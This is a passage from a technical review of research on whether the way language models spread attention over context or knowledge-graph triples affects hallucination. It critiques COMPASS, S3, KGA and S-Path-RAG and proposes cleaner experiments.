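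When each model was trained and tested with the same window, a window narrower than the widest gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets. The gains over the widest window were 1.4 percentage points on WikiCS, 2.4 on Roman-Empire, 1.0 on Amazon-Ratings and 0.4 on PubMed. The best window differed between datasets, and choosing the best of several results exaggerates the benefit. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of attention allocation, because training with each window produced a model with different learned weights.

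A better test on WikiCS changed only the attention window and kept the trained model and the input the same. A model trained with the widest window had an accuracy of 77.5%, which rose to 78.4% when the researchers narrowed the window to three links at test time. This isolates the effect of attention between nodes and modestly supports the view that attending to distant facts can hurt accuracy. But the task is classification, and the experiment didn't restrict how the answer itself attends to the facts.

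Changing attention can also do harm because the model wasn't trained with the new pattern. When the same model could also attend to later nodes, its accuracy fell to 61.0%. This change gave it access to more information, so a lack of relevant facts can't explain the drop. The same concern applies to experiments that randomise attention scores, such as the test of copying heads in *ReDeEP*.

Guan and colleagues also write that training with a window of two or three links improves accuracy when the model later uses the widest window. On WikiCS, training with three links raised accuracy from 77.5% to 77.8%, but training with two links reduced it to 75.0%.

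### Steering attention towards the context

Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, changed attention while a model was writing. A detector estimates the risk of hallucination at each token. When the risk is high, COMPASS adds a number b to the raw attention scores of all context tokens in selected heads. If a head's share of attention on the context was c, the new share is

c′ = c × e^b / (c × e^b + 1 − c)

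A controller adjusts b as the risk changes. It acts on up to 16 heads in each layer of the upper half of the model, mainly heads that already attend strongly to the context.

Hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across seven combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, the rate fell by 4.2 points, and the number of unsupported passages per 100 tokens fell by 18.3%. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the hallucinations. Its labels agreed with human judgments on 93 of the 100 passages the researchers checked.

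COMPASS comes closer than the scrambling experiments to isolating the effect of attention, because it leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. Sahay and colleagues list a control that applies the same change to randomly chosen heads, but they don't publish its results. Without those results, we can't tell whether the choice of heads mattered or whether any similar disturbance would have reduced hallucinations.

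The strength of the intervention is also unclear. In one description, the heads in a layer share a total increase of at most 1. With 16 heads, the average increase per head, b, is at most 0.0625, which would raise a context share of 50% to only 51.6%. In another description, every selected head gets the full increase, so b = 1 would raise the same share to 73%.

Part of the added attention may go to a sink. Sahay and colleagues define the context as starting with the first token, so COMPASS raises that token's score along with those of the other context tokens. Suppose the first token has 0.50 of a head's attention, the useful remainder of the context has 0.20 and everything else has 0.30. With b = 1, the first token's share rises to 0.62, but the useful remainder's share rises only to 0.25.

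COMPASS can't settle whether focused or dispersed attention is riskier, because it raises the scores of all context tokens by the same amount. Within each head it adjusts, the balance of attention between path triples and other triples therefore stays the same. If triple 1 had four times as much attention as triple 3 before the change, it still has four times as much afterwards.

Increasing total attention to the evidence may not help if attention is already high when a model answers wrongly. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, the model wrongly answered yes with a probability of 0.58. Its attention to the image was high in the layers where the wrong answer formed and peaked in the layer that produced the answer.

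Cao and colleagues suggest that the pattern of attention to an image is more informative than the total. They measured how abruptly attention changes between neighbouring parts of the image. Among wrong answers on a set of yes-or-no questions, the layer with the smoothest attention favoured the correct answer in 43% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most attention to the image. However, 43% is still below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between yes and no. Their method for reducing hallucinations uses attention to select a layer and then adjusts the model's output, so it doesn't test whether changing attention would prevent errors.

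### Editing a model and measuring attention entropy

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *S3*, produced models with different attention entropy by editing their weights. They started with pairs of Qwen3 models in which only one model was trained to reason at length before answering. They split the difference between the two models' weights into a part along directions that the original weight matrices already use and a part outside those directions. They then added each part separately to the model without long reasoning.

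In the layers Ma and colleagues examined, adding the outside part made attention more concentrated than in the original model, while adding the part along existing directions made it more dispersed. They then tested the 30-billion-parameter versions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without supporting text.

| Model | Attention entropy | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, % of attempted | Wrong, % of all questions |
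|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside part added | Lowest | 873 | 3,225 | 228 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| Original model | Middle | 826 | 3,384 | 116 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| Part along existing directions added | Highest | 682 | 2,969 | 675 | 81.3 | 68.6 |

Ma and colleagues report the hallucination rate as a percentage of attempted answers, and this rate rises with attention entropy. But the model with the highest entropy declined to answer far more often than the others, so it gave the fewest wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. Whether dispersed attention looks harmful therefore depends on whether the rate includes unanswered questions.

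Ma and colleagues' maths results don't consistently rise or fall with entropy either. Across five sets of competition problems, the original model averaged 54.1%, the model with the most dispersed (highest-entropy) attention 58.6%, and the one with the most concentrated (lowest-entropy) attention 70.2%. The high-entropy model also wrote less than the low-entropy one, averaging 8,891 tokens per problem compared with 15,071, although Ma and colleagues suggest that dispersed attention makes models reason for longer.

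This experiment doesn't isolate attention allocation. The edits affect feed-forward networks as well as attention, so they can change what a model knows, how it reasons and how readily it answers. Also, errors on SimpleQA mostly show gaps in parametric memory, which is a different problem from misreading a subgraph.

### Changing attention to individual triples

Zhai, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion via Bidirectional Information Aggregation*, changed how a model attends to triples. Their method, KGA, keeps the triples out of the ordinary prompt. Each layer computes its usual attention over the prompt, then adds a weighted sum of information from the triples. The weight of triple i depends on its relevance score s:

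weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

In KGA, the triples compete for attention only with each other, not with the instruction or an attention sink. KGA calculates a relevance score by letting each triple attend to the question, which triples cannot do in an ordinary prompt that lists them before the question.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, KGA answered 75.1% of SimpleQuestions correctly, compared with 67.3% for ordinary in-context learning. On two-step questions from PathQuestion, KGA raised accuracy from 73.7% to 98.3%. The way a model receives triples can therefore greatly affect its accuracy, but these results don't isolate the effect of attention allocation, because KGA also encodes the triples separately and adds their information on top of the model's usual attention.

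However, KGA could provide a more direct test. Its temperature, τ, controls how strongly the model favours the most relevant triples. Suppose triple 1 has a relevance score of 2 and the other four film triples have scores of 0. Triple 1 then gets a weight of 0.93 at τ = 0.5, 0.65 at τ = 1 and 0.40 at τ = 2. Changing only the temperature and recording hallucinations would show whether focus or dispersion among the triples does more harm.

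*S-Path-RAG* (2026) proposes a way to compare attention with use. It measures how much attention each path through the graph receives, then removes the path and calculates

effect of a path = ln P(answer with all paths) − ln P(answer without this path)

If removing the path through triple 1 lowers the probability of "Christopher Nolan" from 0.80 to 0.20, the effect is 1.39. If the model already knows the answer and the probability falls only to 0.75, the effect is 0.06. The path could receive the same attention in both cases.

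Removing a path changes the input and redistributes attention among the remaining facts, so this test measures the importance of the path, not of its attention weight. *S-Path-RAG* also trains attention to match the scores the system has assigned to the paths, so agreement between the two may result from that training.

Applying COMPASS's adjustment only to path triples could provide a cleaner test. Within a single head, adding 0.26 to these triples' raw scores would raise a path share of 85% to 88%, the difference between Li and colleagues' two low-SAS groups on one-step questions. If attention allocation caused the difference in their results, this increase should cut the hallucination rate from about 22% towards 11%. On two-step questions, adding 0.58 would raise the path share from 85% to 91%, and the hallucination rate should rise from about 18% towards 54%. Making the same change to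 randomly chosen triples would show whether any effect came from the path or just from disturbing the model.
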